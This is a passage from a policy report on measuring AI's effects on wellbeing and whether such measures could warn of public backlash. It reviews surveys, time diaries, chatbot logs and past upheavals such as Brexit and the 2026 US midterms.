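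The estimate cannot be negative, which is a more serious problem for an early warning. Someone who would pay to be rid of AI would accept $1 to give it up, and would count as getting almost no benefit. The survey also excludes people who have never used AI. The total would therefore be positive even if AI made half the country miserable and the other half slightly happier.

The question also asks about giving up AI while everyone else keeps it. Suppose ten freelance illustrators each demand $100 a month to give it up because they would lose work to rivals who still had it. The survey would count their fear of falling behind as $1,000 of monthly benefit. Yet all ten might prefer a world in which none of them had AI, because they earn no more than before and feel less proud of their drawings.

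Dependence has a similar effect. A student who can no longer write an essay without ChatGPT would need more money to give it up than one who can, so a loss of skill would raise the estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they do not account for addiction or for lost or gained expertise. People may also be wrong about what they would miss. Someone could sincerely ask for $100 to give up ChatGPT and then feel less lonely without it, as Zhao and colleagues' trial suggests.

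Some of these gaps would be easy to narrow. In the March survey, 20% of respondents also said they were very or somewhat likely to lose their job to new technology within five years. Comparing their valuations of AI with other people's would show whether the people who value AI most also fear it most. Asking users and non-users what they would pay for nobody to have AI would produce negative valuations where people felt harmed by it.

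### The value of staying alive

According to *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, Philip Trammell and Charles Jones base their method on the value of a statistical life. This is a much broader measure than the value of a single service. If workers need an extra $1,000 a year to accept a job that kills one more worker in 10,000 each year, 10,000 workers together receive $10 million for one expected death, and that sum is the value of a statistical life. Governments use such figures to decide whether safety rules are worth their cost.

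People who enjoy their lives more should pay more to avoid dying, but so should people who simply have more money. Trammell and Jones correct for this by allowing for the fact that an extra dollar matters less to someone richer. In simplified form:

lifetime wellbeing = value of a statistical life × benefit of an extra dollar

If the value of a statistical life rose tenfold while the benefit of an extra dollar halved, wellbeing would have risen fivefold. On Trammell and Jones's main assumptions, Americans' lifetime wellbeing has risen five- to sevenfold since 1940, whereas it has only doubled by measures based on consumption. The method is appealing because it should pick up anything that makes life more or less worth living, including new inventions, crime and political freedom. They suggest it could capture benefits of AI that GDP misses.

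They call the calculation "just suggestive". Under less favourable assumptions about interest rates and incomes, wellbeing has barely risen since 1940 or has even fallen. They also note that people may value survival more for other reasons, such as no longer believing in heaven.

The measure is far too insensitive to serve as a warning system. If AI made life 1% less worthwhile for everyone, the $1,000 in extra pay that workers demand for a dangerous job would fall to about $990, and ordinary changes in wages would hide this. AI could also make office jobs scarce. People might then accept dangerous work for less extra pay because they had fewer alternatives, and it would look as if they valued their lives less.

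### Speed, coverage and independence

The table compares four of these sources with the ATUS.

| Source | Delay before publication | Who or what is missing | Who controls the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATUS | About six months after the year ends | Children under 15, people who decline | BLS |
| Home browsing | 14 months for the 2024 data | Phones, life offline | Comscore |
| ChatGPT logs | Less than a month | Non-users, children, company accounts | OpenAI |
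| Claude logs | Less than a month | Non-users | Anthropic |
| Survey on giving up AI | About a month | Non-users | University researchers |

The chatbot companies' main advantage is speed, and Anthropic (2026) says one purpose of its index is to give policymakers early notice. Surveys can also be quick. For example, Bather and colleagues analysed a Census Bureau survey from March 2026 within the year. Comscore collects browsing data continuously, so the delay there comes largely from research and writing.

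Official surveys have better coverage because statisticians select people at random, whether or not they use AI. Comscore recruits households by offering incentives. In the browsing study, 39% of households had a head aged 45 to 54, compared with 18% of American households with internet access. Blank and colleagues reweighted the data to correct for age and income, but they could not correct for whatever makes a family willing to let a company track its browsing. Chatbot logs cover a huge number of people (OpenAI says over a billion use ChatGPT), but they leave out non-users, who may resent AI most.

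OpenAI and Anthropic choose the categories, run the classifiers and decide whether to keep publishing. Outsiders can download OpenAI's monthly shares but can't check them against the messages. Even well-meant changes can make figures harder to compare over time, as when Anthropic replaced its samples from a single week with daily ones. If signs appeared in the logs that people were becoming dependent on a chatbot, the company that made it would have a commercial reason to change the category or stop releasing the figures. BLS has much less reason to hide an unwelcome result about AI because it doesn't sell AI products.

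## Have such measures foreseen political upheaval before?

Even a fast and complete measure is useless as a warning if it does not change before people turn against a government or a technology. Earlier upheavals are the best place to check. Researchers have often found signs of trouble in data collected before revolutions, referendums and elections. But nearly all of these researchers already knew the outcome, which makes such signs much easier to find.

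### Egypt and Tunisia before 2011

Gallup classes people as "thriving" if they rate both their present life and the life they expect in five years highly on its ladder. Clifton and Morales report in *Egyptians', Tunisians' Well-Being Plummets Despite GDP Gains* that the share of Egyptians who were thriving fell by 17 percentage points between 2005 and 2010, to 12%. In Tunisia the share fell by 10 points from 2008. Both economies grew over the same period. Tunisia's GDP per person rose from $7,182 in 2005 to $9,489 in 2010, and few if any observers expected a revolution there, according to The National's *Pre-revolution Tunisians were growing gloomier, poll shows*.

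The falls were far too large to be chance. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people a year in each country before 2009 and about 2,000 afterwards, enough to detect a change of roughly five points. The last interviews before the uprisings ended in late October 2010, and Tunisians began protesting that December, so in principle somebody could have warned of unrest.

Nobody seems to have used these wellbeing figures to foresee the uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt. Clifton and Morales published them on 2 February 2011, after protesters had toppled Tunisia's government. According to HuffPost's *Egyptian, Tunisian Well-Being Dropped As GDP Rose*, that was the ninth day of the protests in Egypt. Shortly before, Gallup had promised a story on wellbeing in the two countries and listed what it had already published about them, including an 18-point fall in Egyptians' approval of US leadership.

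Gallup also described the thriving figure as one of dozens of wellbeing measures it uses. If an analyst has thirty measures and each has a one-in-ten chance of falling sharply in any given period, about three will have fallen sharply before any event, whether or not they were related to it.

The timing of any warning is also unclear. According to HuffPost, the largest drop in Egypt came between 2007 and 2008, more than two years before the uprising. A minister who took it as a warning would have seen no revolution in 2009 or 2010 and might reasonably have stopped trusting the measure.

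Libya, Yemen, Iraq, Morocco and the Palestinian Territories had equally low scores in 2010, according to Clifton and Morales. Libya and Yemen also had uprisings in 2011, which counts in the measure's favour, but the revolts spread from country to country, so these are not independent successes. Morocco's king survived smaller protests. Clifton and Morales argue that the trend matters as well as the level, but they do not say how many of the 150 or so countries that Gallup surveys had similar falls without a revolution. Readers need that number to judge how seriously to take a ten-point fall.

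### Wellbeing and governments' share of the vote

Elections offer many more cases. In *Happiness and Voting Behavior* (2019), the economist George Ward matched general elections in 15 EU countries since 1973 with the Eurobarometer, an EU opinion survey that asks about life satisfaction roughly twice a year. He reports that governing parties did better when average life satisfaction was higher in the months before the vote. A one-standard-deviation increase in life satisfaction was associated with a gain of about 8 percentage points in their vote share. After he controlled for the state of the economy, the gain was about 6 points, compared with 3 for a similar increase in economic growth.

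*Happiness and voting* (Ward, 2020) calls wellbeing a strong predictor of election results, using "predictor" in a technical sense. *Does happiness affect how we vote?* (Ward, 2015) plots governing parties' actual vote shares against predicted ones, but the predictions come from a formula fitted to those same elections. Formulas usually do worse at forecasting an election whose result is not yet in the data.

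Even within the sample, life satisfaction alone explains only about 9% of the variation in governing parties' vote shares within countries, and economic growth about 6.5%. If a government's vote share typically lands 10 points above or below its country's average, knowing life satisfaction would reduce the typical prediction error to about 9.5 points, and knowing growth would reduce it to about 9.7. Life satisfaction is a better predictor than growth, the standard economic indicator, but neither would help a government much in predicting its chances.

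The link between life satisfaction and support for the government seems to be partly causal. Ward describes a study by Federica Liberini and others that followed 4,882 Britons from 1996 to 2008. When people became satisfied with their lives, they were 1.9 percentage points more likely to support the governing party, or 1.6 points after adjusting for their finances. People who were widowed became less happy and less likely to support the government, although the government was hardly to blame for their loss.

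If voters punish governments for grief, a fall in life satisfaction might predict losses for the party in power without identifying the cause, which makes it harder to use as a warning about AI. A government could lose an election because of a flu epidemic, and its successor could have the same AI policy.

Unhappy people may also be less likely to vote. In an American survey of about 1,300 people in 2000, those most satisfied with their lives were 6.7 percentage points more likely to vote than the least satisfied, after adjustment for education and other differences. Satisfaction had no significant link with protesting. Election results might therefore underrepresent some of the people AI harms most.

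Votes for populist parties, which claim to defend ordinary people against a corrupt elite, are closer to what this report means by backlash. In the 2017 French presidential election, supporters of the right-wing populist Marine Le Pen were on average less satisfied with their lives than the supporters of any other main candidate. In American counties that swung to Donald Trump by more than ten points in 2016, 7.1% of people rated their lives at 4 or below, compared with 3.4% in counties that swung by more than ten points the other way.

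But Ward notes that in the nine European countries with the longest records, the share of people dissatisfied with their lives did not rise noticeably as populist parties gained support. Life satisfaction helps identify who votes for populists, but it would not have predicted that more people would do so.

Ward suggests several explanations. People in Western Europe have reported more worry, sadness and anger since 2010, so questions about emotions might have done better than questions about life as a whole. In the American counties, however, stress, anger and worry had no significant link with the swing to Trump. Wellbeing could also have become more unequal while the average held steady, but Ward notes that this inequality did not rise significantly in Western Europe over the decade. Alternatively, populist politicians may have become better at winning over people who were already unhappy,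 or social media and the loss of trust in elites after the 2008 financial crisis may have made those people more willing to listen. In either case, wellbeing surveys could not have given a warning, because wellbeing had not changed.

### The Brexit referendum

According to *Who voted for Brexit?* by Fetzer, Novy and Becker, bookmakers and pollsters expected Britain to vote to stay in the European Union in June 2016. Two teams later asked whether unhappiness could explain the unexpected vote to leave. Both used Understanding Society, the UK's largest household survey, which had asked people whether the country should leave.

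In *Was Brexit Caused by the Unhappy and the Old?*, Liberini, Oswald and colleagues (2017) analysed about 8,000 interviews from the first half of 2016. Only the 2% of people who were completely dissatisfied with their lives stood out as keener to leave the EU, and overall life satisfaction, measured as a single score, had no significant effect in the fullest version of the analysis. Feelings about money mattered much more. People who found it very difficult to manage financially were about 13 percentage points more likely to favour leaving than people who were living comfortably. In *Was Brexit triggered by the old and unhappy?*, Liberini, Oswald and colleagues (2019) add that feelings about income predicted anti-EU views much better than actual income did.

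Alabrese, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Who Voted for Brexit?*, found a similar result among 13,136 people. Those dissatisfied with life overall were 2.5 percentage points more likely to favour leaving, but the difference disappeared after accounting for satisfaction with health, income and leisure. People dissatisfied with their amount of leisure were instead 6.3 points more likely to want to remain, perhaps because they tended to be younger and better educated.

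Alabrese and colleagues also tested how well their formulas could predict people's views, by fitting them to a random two-thirds of the sample and then guessing the views of the remaining third. Guessing that everybody wanted to remain would have been right 57.8% of the time. Their best formula, which combined personal characteristics with facts about the local area, was right 64.6% of the time, or for about seven more people in every 100.

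The formula had not been fitted to the people in the remaining third, but they had answered the same survey over the same period. The test therefore shows that the patterns were not flukes of the first group. It does not show that the formula would have worked at the next vote, or that anyone could have used it to predict this one. A survey can also identify which kinds of people are discontented and still get the result wrong. Only 42% of this sample favoured leaving, compared with 51.9% of voters on the day. Liberini and colleagues had the same problem, with 37.5% in favour, and suspected that the survey or turnout was to blame.

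### Robots and imports

Economists have also studied voters' exposure to machines and foreign competition, the closest parallel to AI exposure. Such exposure is especially useful for forecasting because analysts can calculate it before anyone has been harmed.

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, estimated how exposed each American area was to industrial robots between 2011 and 2015:

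exposure = sum over industries of (share of local workers in the industry × national rise in robots per thousand workers in that industry)

If a fifth of a town's workers make cars, the car industry adds ten robots per thousand workers, and no other local industry adds any, the town's robot exposure score is 2. The average score was 0.82. Frey and colleagues compared 3,108 counties and found that between 2012 and 2016, those at the 75th percentile of exposure swung to the Republicans by 1.33 percentage points more than those at the 25th.

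The gap shrinks to about 0.36 points when they compare counties within the same state and adjust for things like education, race and Chinese imports. To separate the effect of robots from other local troubles, they also estimated exposure from each area's mix of industries in 1980, which gave a larger effect of about 0.86 points. Using that estimate, they calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency, if robot exposure had hardly grown.

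That headline depends on the larger estimate, and even then Clinton's hypothetical margin in Pennsylvania is 0.01 points. If the smaller estimate is right, Clinton wins Michigan by the same calculation, but Trump still wins Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and the presidency. An analyst might have worked out before the election which counties had the most robots, but the size of the effect comes from the 2016 votes themselves, so nobody could have used it to forecast them.

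In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) measured individual Western Europeans' exposure to robots by combining the jobs someone with that person's characteristics would probably have held before automation, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how quickly the country was adopting robots. Using a person's likely job instead of their current one matters because a welder who lost his job to a robot and now works as a security guard would otherwise look unexposed. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right.

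*Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) examines the political effects of competition from China, whose share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010. The American districts most exposed to this competition became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress in every election from 2010 to 2016. Imports had risen fastest just after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, so a map of exposure from the early 2000s would have identified these districts years before the shift.

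However, the map would have been a poor guide to how they would vote. Majority-white exposed areas turned towards conservative Republicans, while majority-minority ones turned towards liberal Democrats. Republicans had also supported free trade since the 1950s, so a forecaster might well have expected people hurt by imports to vote against them. Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive".

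People lost jobs or pay in all these shocks, and ordinary economic statistics recorded at least some of the damage. The shocks are therefore good evidence that economic losses can change votes, but much weaker evidence about whether a loss that leaves pay untouched, such as the illustrator's lost pride in her drawings, could do the same.

### Lost status

Research on social status comes closer to that kind of loss. Gidron and Hall's *The Politics of Social Status* (2017) used surveys from twenty developed democracies that asked people where they stood in society. People who placed themselves lower were more likely to support right-wing populist parties. In many of these countries, the social status of men without a college education had fallen relative to others since 1987. Gidron and Hall connect this decline to the loss of secure, well-paid jobs for less skilled workers, and to a culture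 that increasingly values high skill over hard work.

If they are right, AI could affect politics by lowering an occupation's prestige even if the job still pays well. A question about status might reveal this when wages do not. But the evidence describes a slow change over about three decades, and the two trends could have coincided for other reasons. People who are pessimistic about their own standing may also be drawn to populists regardless of what has happened to their jobs.

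Gidron and Hall note that populist support is especially strong among people a few rungs above the bottom of the social ladder. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far right political parties* describes the far right's core supporters as people who feel they have something to lose. A statistical office that counted only people on the lowest rungs would miss these supporters. It would do better to ask people whether their social standing has changed in the past few years and whether they expect it to change in the next few.

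### Do feelings add anything to exposure?

Governments may not need to ask how people feel if exposure already identifies those likely to turn to populists. Anelli and colleagues found that exposure to robots still mattered after they adjusted for status threat, hostility to immigrants, traditional values and globalisation. But they also found that exposure and these other influences affected each other, which suggests that an exposed worker who feels looked down on may react differently from one who does not.

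An earlier version of the study, *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), reports that people exposed to robots also had lower wellbeing, a gloomier view of the economy and less satisfaction with government. It treats these as possible steps by which exposure affects voting. If that is right, adding wellbeing to a formula that already includes exposure might improve it only slightly, because much of the difference in wellbeing would itself result from exposure.

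Wellbeing surveys could still help by showing differences between places with the same exposure score. Suppose two towns have equally high exposure, but in one of them the displaced workers found good jobs at a new hospital. A survey of how people felt would show which town was in trouble.

The kind of question also matters. In the elections Ward studied, life satisfaction added some predictive power beyond growth and unemployment. In the Brexit studies, it added almost nothing after accounting for how people felt about their money or health. Narrower questions look more promising for predicting a vote on a particular issue.

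### Why most warnings would be wrong

Even a fairly accurate indicator gives mostly false alarms when the event it warns of is rare. If 50 of a country's 1,000 regions see a backlash in a given year, an indicator that flags 80% of those and 20% of the other 950 would give 40 correct warnings and 190 false ones. Only about 17% of its warnings would be right.

The general formula, in which "base rate" means the share of regions that see a backlash, is:

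share of warnings that are right = (base rate × share caught) ÷ (base rate × share caught + (1 − base rate) × share wrongly flagged)

The table shows what happens when the indicator improves.

| Indicator | Backlashes flagged | Other regions flagged | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 17% |
| Catches every backlash | 50 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 21% |
| Wrongly flags only 5% of other regions | 40 of 50 | about 48 of 950 | 46% |
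| Two independent indicators that must agree | 32 of 50 | 38 of 950 | 46% |

Cutting false alarms helps a great deal, but catching more backlashes hardly helps because so few are left to catch. The last row cuts false alarms by requiring exposure and wellbeing to agree, which assumes that the two indicators' errors are unrelated. If exposure lowers wellbeing, as Anelli and colleagues found with robots, wellbeing may well be low even in exposed regions that have no backlash, and the wellbeing indicator would repeat many of the exposure indicator's false alarms.

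A warning that is right 17% of the time still has some value. A flagged region is about three and a half times as likely to see a backlash as an average one, while an unflagged region has a risk of only 1.3%. That could justify sending researchers to investigate a region, but hardly an expensive programme in all 230 flagged regions.

These rates are invented, because none of the studies described here measured how often such an indicator raises false alarms. Most of the studies started from an upheaval and looked for what came before it. To estimate the rate of false alarms, a researcher would have to list every region or country the indicator flagged and count how many had no upheaval.

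### Testing a forecast on a later event

The past cases give reasonable grounds for thinking that exposure, money worries and low status can identify the people and places most likely to turn against established parties, but much weaker grounds for predicting when they will do so. Of the studies here, only the one by Alabrese and colleagues reports testing its model on people whose data were not used to fit it, and that test covered the same referendum.

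A real test would fix the formula first and then apply it to a later election. Ward's data on about 140 elections would allow this. A researcher could estimate the link between life satisfaction and votes from the elections before 2000, predict the later ones, and check whether the predictions beat a simple rule, such as assuming that each government repeats its last result. A similar test of Frey and colleagues' method could estimate the effect of robots on the 2008 to 2012 swing and use it to predict 2016.

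Time diaries would be harder to test because local samples are so small. The ATUS's long-run average of about 11,500 interviews a year works out to about 16 for each of the 722 local labour markets that Frey and colleagues used. Comparing states would be more practical, with about 230 respondents per state each year, but samples of that size would still reveal only large changes in how people spend their time.

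Household production accounts provide even less evidence. The US account has one national figure a year, and there have been only fifteen presidential elections since its first year, 1965. For the first nine, the account relied on a few scattered surveys, because annual time diaries began only in 2003. The comparable UK series starts in 2005 and covers six general elections, including one that same year and one in the aftermath of the pandemic. With so few elections, a researcher who tried several versions of the account would almost certainly find one that seemed to have predicted the results.

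## Did any measure warn of the opposition to AI seen in 2026?

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 are a more direct test than those earlier upheavals, because some of the opposition was to AI itself. Household production accounts and time diaries gave no warning of this opposition, and the federal surveys that covered AI were mildly reassuring. Opinion polls showed concern about AI more than three years before the vote, but it is much less clear that lost care, identity or meaning contributed to the opposition.

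### The opposition and the midterms

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans were uneasy about AI. In a late September poll by the research centre AP-NORC, 64% of adults thought it was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In an October poll, 57% called AI bad for society and about two-thirds opposed building more data centres, the large computing sites that AI runs on (ABC News, 2026, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

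Question wording affects such figures, so *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that recruited people at random. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive.

In November some voters could act on these views directly. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, in ten states, went against the industry. AI-focused campaign groups seeking tighter control of the technology spent $44.4 million, while those backed by the industry spent $27.9 million.

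AI was also an issue in bigger races. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa unseated the governor of Texas after promising an immediate halt to new data centres. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes this at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

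Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that AI did not decide how people voted except in certain local races and ballot measures. The journalist Casey Newton gives AI more weight, according to Newsroom America's summary of his column, but also says voters punished Republicans over high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption.

These views can be reconciled. Voters can call any number of issues "major", and a lifelong Democrat who hates data centres would have voted Democratic anyway. In the September poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither, so AI gave most people little reason to switch parties. The ballot measures are stronger evidence because people voted only on data centres. But such measures probably reach the ballot mostly where residents already object, so 40 out of 41 overstates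 the opposition in a typical town.

### What each measure had shown before the vote

Two federal surveys had asked about AI. One was the Census Bureau's pulse survey, which contacts a sample of about 30,000 households every other month and supplied the data on American workers that Bather and colleagues analysed. In June 2025 it asked about AI use at home and users' opinions of AI. The Bureau published the answers ten months later, according to its *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026). USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that 57% of adults lived in a household where someone had recently used AI. Among them, 42% thought it made them more productive and 24% worried about its effect on their careers.

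The Federal Reserve first asked about generative AI at work in its October 2025 household survey. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a quarter of workers used it and that 81% of those users said it saved time. Users were more likely to expect career benefits than to fear replacement.

The table compares these surveys with the older tools, with two polls and with Glassdoor's (2026) analysis of the reviews employees post about their employers on its website. One poll comes from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The delay is the time between the end of the period covered and publication.

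| Measure | Period covered | Published | Delay | Findings on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK household account | To 2023 | December 2025 | 24 months | None |
| US household production account | To 2024 | June 2026 | 18 months | None |
| Census pulse survey | June 2025 | April 2026 | 10 months | 24% of users worried about their careers |
| Federal Reserve household survey | October 2025 | May 2026 | 7 months | More users expected career benefits than feared replacement |
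| ATUS | 2025 | June 2026 | 6 months | None, as it had no questions on AI |
| Census pulse survey | March 2026 | August 2026 | 5 months | Over half of workers used AI at work |
| Pew poll | June 2026 | August 2026 | 7 weeks | 52% more concerned than excited |
| Glassdoor job reviews | To early June 2026 | June 2026 | Under 3 weeks | 53% of mentions negative |
| AP-NORC poll | September 2026 | October 2026 | 10 days | 64% thought AI was developing too fast |

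On election day, the newest time diary in the published ATUS data was ten months old, and the newest US household production figures covered a year that had ended 22 months earlier. ONS released a newer edition of the UK account that November. Faster publication would not have helped much, since neither account separates out AI. BLS has proposed AI questions for the ATUS, but they would not begin until January 2027.

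The Census Bureau has shown that official survey results can come out faster. It took ten months to publish its June 2025 survey results but only about five to publish those from March 2026, according to the bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*.

However, an official who relied on the Census and Federal Reserve figures in spring 2026 would probably have concluded there was little to worry about. Both surveys asked people who used AI how it had affected them. Many opponents of AI don't use it, or object to what they think it will do to other people. In the ABC poll, a clear majority thought AI was bad for society, but people split almost evenly on whether it was good or bad for them personally.

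### Attitudes moved first

Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited. Roser notes that the 2021 question was worded slightly differently.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
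| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

The national figure jumped 14 points between 2022 and 2023, as chatbots were becoming widely known. Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for its latest survey, which implies that two surveys of that size would reliably detect a change of about 3.6 points. The jump was therefore real and came more than three years before the midterms.

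The national figure would still have been hard to use as a warning. The 2024 presidential election passed in between, and on the day of the 2026 vote, *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) still described the midterms as the first test of voters' feelings about the AI race. An official who had prepared for a backlash in 2023 might have given up by 2025. The figure then stayed between 50% and 52%, so it doesn't help explain why the opposition became organised when it did.

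Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. These changes roughly cancelled out, so the national average did not show them. If the June sample had the same mix of ages as Pew's February one, the smallest reliably detectable change would be about 10 points for the younger group and 7 for the older one, so both shifts are probably real.

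The other long-running series was falsely reassuring. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, about a year and a half before the midterms, then rose to 39% in May 2026. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Young adults are the only group for whom both series gave a consistent signal before the vote.

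Polls from different organisations can't simply be combined to fill the gaps. In 2026 the share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was 63% in Pew's February survey, 71% in a May poll by YouGov (2026), and 64% in September. The apparent rise and fall may only reflect different questions, since Pew let people answer "not sure" and 16% did. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the same question twice, the results did not change. In February and March, 17% of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect and 42% a negative one, and the summer figures were identical (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*).

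Few comparable polls on AI go back far, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026). The time diaries go back much further but show no matching shift, and socialising began to fall long before chatbots. The evidence on wellbeing is thinner, and studies of workers in contact with AI have found small differences in both directions. In the Federal Reserve's survey, 73% of adults said they were at least doing all right financially, the same as a year earlier.

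People may have been reacting to harm they expected but had not yet experienced. Or they may have experienced some harm, but too little for these surveys to detect. The diaries' samples are too small to distinguish between these explanations.

### Complaints in job reviews

Glassdoor's data come closer to an answer because they are so large. Its economists searched 6.4 million reviews by American employees for words such as "AI" and "ChatGPT". The share mentioning AI more than tripled in the year to May 2026. Reviewers list pros and cons separately. In 2025, 55% of the reviews that mentioned AI did so only under pros and 41% only under cons. By 2026, the figures were 43% and 53%.

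This shift appeared in print in June, over four months before the midterms. It also surprised Glassdoor, whose economists had concluded at the end of 2025 that AI was not yet lowering employees' morale. They now called that view too optimistic.

People choose whether to write a review and whether to mention AI in it. If workers who disliked AI began to mention it while contented ones stayed silent, the share of negative mentions would rise even if nobody changed their mind. Some complaints also don't express opposition to AI. *Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026) reproduces the breakdown from a fuller Glassdoor report in August, in which 9% of the criticisms were that the company was moving too slowly on AI.

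Glassdoor also tested whether job satisfaction had fallen in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, which includes translators and web developers. It compared the change in their ratings after the start of 2022 with the change in all other occupations' ratings. Across 7.25 million reviews, it found no statistically significant difference in overall satisfaction or in ratings of career opportunities.

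With that many reviews, a small sample can't be the reason. But the comparison treats January 2022 to June 2026 as one period. If exposed workers' ratings had dropped by 0.1 points in 2026 alone, the average over the whole period would have fallen by only about 0.01. Another explanation, from Glassdoor, is that fear has spread well beyond the exposed occupations. In that case, everyone's satisfaction could have fallen without the comparison showing it.

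### The reasons people give

In the August report, fear of replacement made up 20% of workers' criticisms, pressure to use AI tools 14%, neglect of the company's main business 13%, and the use of AI for staff communications or surveillance 10%. None of these categories is a loss of meaning, although being forced to use a tool is a loss of autonomy, which is close to it. Merchant concludes that people's feelings about AI at work depend on how much power they have there, and notes that directors and other leaders were the most positive.

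Distrust of employers also seems to matter. In an analysis described by HR Dive, 27.5% of AI-related reviews were negative at companies whose leaders talked about AI more than they used it, compared with 7.2% at companies that adopted it quietly.

Ordinary labour statistics may be enough to explain the hostility to AI in at least one occupation. Insurance claims adjusters were the most hostile group in the August report, with 98% negative. Claims Journal (2026) quotes Glassdoor's view that their anxiety is justified, because job postings and payrolls in the occupation had both fallen steeply over the past year. Fortune (2026) describes a California study that found no statewide jump in unemployment claims from exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release, but did find more claims from college-educated workers in highly exposed jobs. Where people are losing work, that alone can explain their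 anger, though they may also be suffering a hidden loss of identity.

The wider public gives similar reasons. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions, 54% that inequality would grow and 33% that humans would go extinct. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, said his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own. He still has his job, and the harm he anticipates is largely the loss of a wage.

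Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a growing number of Americans think AI does more harm than good in education. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Pew's February survey, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure.

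Opposition to data centres may have little to do with how anyone uses AI. Residents who like using chatbots can still object to higher electricity bills, noise or the loss of farmland. Noise and a spoiled view are non-market harms, but a survey of AI users' wellbeing would not measure them. A map of proposed sites would have better predicted where these votes would take place.

Party politics explains part of the rest. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose by 20 points to 74%, while the share among Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Over the same period, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. People's home lives and jobs are unlikely to have changed in opposite directions by party in two years, so these shifts probably reflect who was in charge.

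The direct evidence for the non-market explanation is weaker. Gottfried and colleagues report that in a Pew survey, 72% of chatbot users thought chatbots neither helped nor hurt their relationships, while 15% thought they hurt and 13% thought they helped. For happiness, 74% reported no effect, 16% a benefit and 9% a harm. Such answers could miss real losses. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who gave up ChatGPT became less lonely on average, yet many reported little change in their social lives. Pew also asked these questions only of chatbot users, so the results leave out non-users affected by other people's use.

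People do expect AI to cause losses that are not financial. Some fear that people will stop making their own decisions, and most respondents to Elon University's polls agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose. But Jacobs found that workers who expected AI to replace them were no more likely to vote for populists, and people who expect a loss of purpose will not necessarily vote against a data centre.

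Fears about jobs and safety, distrust of companies and the government, and local objections to data centres together seem enough to explain most of the opposition. Loss of care, identity or meaning may have added to it, but pollsters rarely list these as possible reasons. The five risks that ABC News reports include nothing about relationships or meaningful work, so people worried mainly about those could not say so.

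Young adults are the best remaining case for the non-market explanation. Their concern has grown the most, and according to Pew they mostly think AI will make connection and creativity harder to find. But over the same two years, the share of them expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%. Either worry could have driven the increase in concern. A pollster could ask the same young people about both worries, then check which one better predicted whether they voted, protested or campaigned against AI.

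## How could governments use these measures in AI policy?

Suppose a pollster found that young people's fear of losing their sense of purpose predicted their votes better than their fear of losing jobs did. A government would still need a way to act on the finding. It could start a review when some measure fell, use the measure to forecast which rules the public will demand, or include changes in wellbeing in a particular policy's cost-benefit analysis.

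### Triggers and forecasts

A trigger is a rule, set in advance, that commits a government to act when a measure reaches a certain level. The United States, for example, automatically extends unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment rate passes a set level. A government could similarly promise a review whenever life satisfaction in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 0.2 points relative to everyone else's. This promise would make it harder for ministers to explain away a bad figure.

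Triggers need regular data, which rules out the US household production account because BEA updates it only periodically. Triggers also produce false alarms, since a government tracking many occupations would see some falls by chance. A few false alarms are acceptable if each leads to a review that takes a few officials a month, but not if each automatically bans some use of AI.

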